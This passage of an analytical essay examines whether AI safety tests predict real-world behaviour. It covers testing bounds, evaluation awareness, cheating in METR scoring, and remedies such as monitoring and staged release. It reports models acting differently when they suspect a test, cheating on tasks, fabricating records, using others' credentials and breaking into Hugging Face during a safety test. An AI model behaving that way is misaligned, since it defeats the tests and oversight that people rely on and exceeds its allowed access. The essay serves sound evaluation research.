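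The tester would need about 300,000 random photographs to have a 95% chance of seeing snow at least once. A tester who thought of snow could photograph a hundred snowy roads in an afternoon. Srivastava's bound for testers who choose their own inputs is (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is about 0.000002 in this example. This is small because the dangerous inputs in his proof are scattered at random, so they are as rare in use as in tests. The large bound therefore applies to testers who only sample from a fixed test distribution, and in practice to conditions that nobody thought to include. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, though, someone could deliberately build a model whose dangerous behaviour no efficient black-box tester would find.

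Srivastava contrasts this with a white-box tester, who applies a probe to the model's internals to detect when the condition is present. He concludes that such a tester can estimate the loss in use to within ε_R, with a failure probability of at most η, from

m ≥ (18 / γ²ε_R²) ln(12/η)

samples, where γ is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a useless one. With a perfect probe, a margin of five points and 95% confidence, this comes to about 39,500.

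But the comparison is unfair, because only the white-box tester gets samples from actual use. With the same samples, the black-box tester could score the model's outputs and average the scores. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the same margin with about 740 samples and no probe. The theorem therefore shows the value of data from use, not of looking inside the model.

The proof also contains a mistake, which matters when the probe is imperfect. Suppose the condition occurs in 10% of uses, the model fails whenever it occurs and never otherwise, and the probe is right 90% of the time whether or not the condition occurs. The true failure rate is 10%, but Srivastava's formulas for correcting the probe's errors give 1.2%, however many samples the tester collects. A probe could still save effort where running it takes less work than scoring outputs, provided the testers knew which condition to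 train it on.

### Models that recognise tests

Tests often contain signs that they are tests, and these signs are rare in ordinary use. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results may not apply to ordinary use.

Recent commercial models recognise tests well when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a total of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. For each of the three companies, the newest model scored highest. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83, for example, and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87.

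These figures depend on the method used. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in the ratings was explained by which model had produced the real-use transcript, enough to change the ranking of the tested models. Their real-use transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic. The scores measure whether a model can tell tests from real use when prompted to, not whether it does so unprompted or acts on the difference.

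The evidence on whether evaluation awareness increases with model size is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that it rose predictably with size. The study excluded the Qwen models because their results looked anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) included Qwen among 11 models from three families. In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the internal signal of evaluation awareness did not rise steadily with size and sometimes fell.

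*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters recognise tests. Only 24 did better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.714, below the human figure of 0.819. A tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07 to AUROC, whereas training a model to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17. Much of the apparent awareness was recognition of formatting. On prompts whose format did not give the answer away, one model's AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Newer commercial models recognise tests better than older ones, but their makers changed the training as well as the size, and training may well matter more.

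Other measurements track whether awareness of being tested affects what models do. In Anthropic's audits of its own models, reviewers use interpretability tools to judge whether a model internally treated the situation as a test and whether this influenced a real choice. The forum writer cheema (2026) writes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this happened in 32% of transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that the company does not report how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Different measures can also give conflicting results. *claude opus 4 8 the system card* describes two for Opus 4.8, one of which showed more awareness than in earlier models and the other less.

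Test results can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. OpenAI tested whether six of its models respect warnings and compared the results with their behaviour in similar real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models' reasoning included references to being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use. Yet all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

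A model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to explain part of this. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material. In the latter case, it presumably mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The researchers caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately.

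Other models behave better when told of a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt to say that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice picked a single environment where an effect was likely, and calls the result tentative. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli describes a separate experiment with ten models. Models followed a rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers. The gap ranged from about 5 to 50 points and was not largest in the largest model.

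Developers with access to a model's internals can estimate how much suspecting a test changes its behaviour by suppressing its representation of being tested and repeating the test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, some misbehaviour became modestly more common, including cooperation with misuse. The blogger thezvi quotes the company's two interpretations in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may be more willing to assist misuse in real conditions than tests suggest. Or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of real attempts.

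### Whether cheating counts as success

A score also depends on what the tester counts as success. In June 2026, METR published estimates of the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust.

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 honestly, passes 30 by cheating and fails 20. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 71% if the tester discards the 30 attempts that involved cheating. Which rate to use depends on the purpose. A customer who wants working software should count a program that only fools the automatic checks as a failure. Someone estimating what the model could do at its best cannot assume that it would have failed those 30 tasks if it had tried them honestly.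 For someone deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised, the 30% cheating rate is probably the most important number.

METR's estimates vary so widely partly because a time horizon comes from a fitted curve. If a model cheats on many of the longest tasks, changing how those attempts are scored moves the point where the curve crosses 50% success, possibly to a length far beyond that of any task in the test. Testers should therefore report cheating separately and publish the result under each scoring rule, as METR did.

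### Which remedies help?

Fresh samples are the best remedy for contamination. If they come from the user's own inputs, they also address distribution shift and conditions that the test designers overlooked. However, a model can still recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI found that models can detect even simulations built from real conversations when the simulated tools return inconsistent results, and that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Samples also become outdated as users change what they ask for.

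In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small group first and expands access if nothing goes wrong. If the model fails badly once in 1,000 uses, a first stage of 10,000 uses will produce about 10 such failures, compared with 1,000 in a million uses. If it fails once in 100,000 uses, the first stage has only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. The early group should also resemble later users. If the hazard classifier is first released to careful volunteers in a warm country, its developers will learn little about how it performs in snow.

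Testing that waits until release may also come too late to prevent harm. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues that a capable, misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal testing, so outside testers should start then. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, which supports his argument.

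Monitoring after release measures behaviour in use directly, but its accuracy depends on how well the monitor detects failures. Suppose a monitor catches 200 failures in a million uses. Reviewers then check 10,000 random uses that it did not flag and find three more failures. This suggests that the monitor missed about 300 failures and caught only 40% of the total. Because this estimate is based on just three failures, the number missed could be anywhere from about 60 to 880. Without the random check, the developer would have reported 200 failures when the best estimate is 500.

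Some failures may also go unnoticed, such as a plausible wrong answer that nobody checked. And monitoring detects harm after it has occurred, which is acceptable for a miscalculated refund but not for a fatal crash.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer's organisation. They could take random samples from real use, examine early versions of a model and check how the company scores cheating. The samples would give them the data from use that the black-box tester in Srivastava's comparison lacks. Embedding could also ease the shortage of time and access faced by outside testers, who, according to Axios, often share a single connection with strict usage limits.

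Independence is harder to secure. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, testers "have to stay on their good side". An evaluator who works in the company's office and needs its permission to publish might feel that pressure more strongly. Embedded evaluations would be more convincing if the evaluators could choose their own samples and publish without the company's approval.

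OpenAI now combines fixed tests, monitoring of training and internal use, and AI agents that search for failures. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports that the company thinks the three together provide stronger evidence than any one alone. That is plausible, since the methods fail in different ways. For example, the searching agents found models that had fabricated records and used other people's credentials, but only monitoring could show how common this is.

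### What would show that tests predict use?

A test can be useful even if models behave differently in use, as long as the difference is consistent. If every model did 20 points worse in a test than in real work, developers could add 20 points to each score. In OpenAI's comparison, the gap varied from 10 to 37 points between models from the same company, so a developer could not have confidently used the average gap to correct a seventh model's score.

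Developers could provide better evidence by publishing predictions before release. For each of 20 models, they might give a 95% interval for how often it will show each of 10 behaviours in use, such as ignoring a warning or claiming to have done work it has not. After release, reviewers would score test transcripts and random samples from real use by the same rules, without knowing which were which. About 190 of the 200 intervals should contain the rate measured in use. If only 150 did, the tests would be much less informative than their margins of error suggest.

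The models should come from several developers and differ in how easily they recognise tests, so that the reviewers can check whether predictions are worse for models that recognise them more easily. The reviewers should also report results separately for users whose inputs differ most from the test data, because accurate predictions for typical users would not show that the tests work for a firm that drives in snow.
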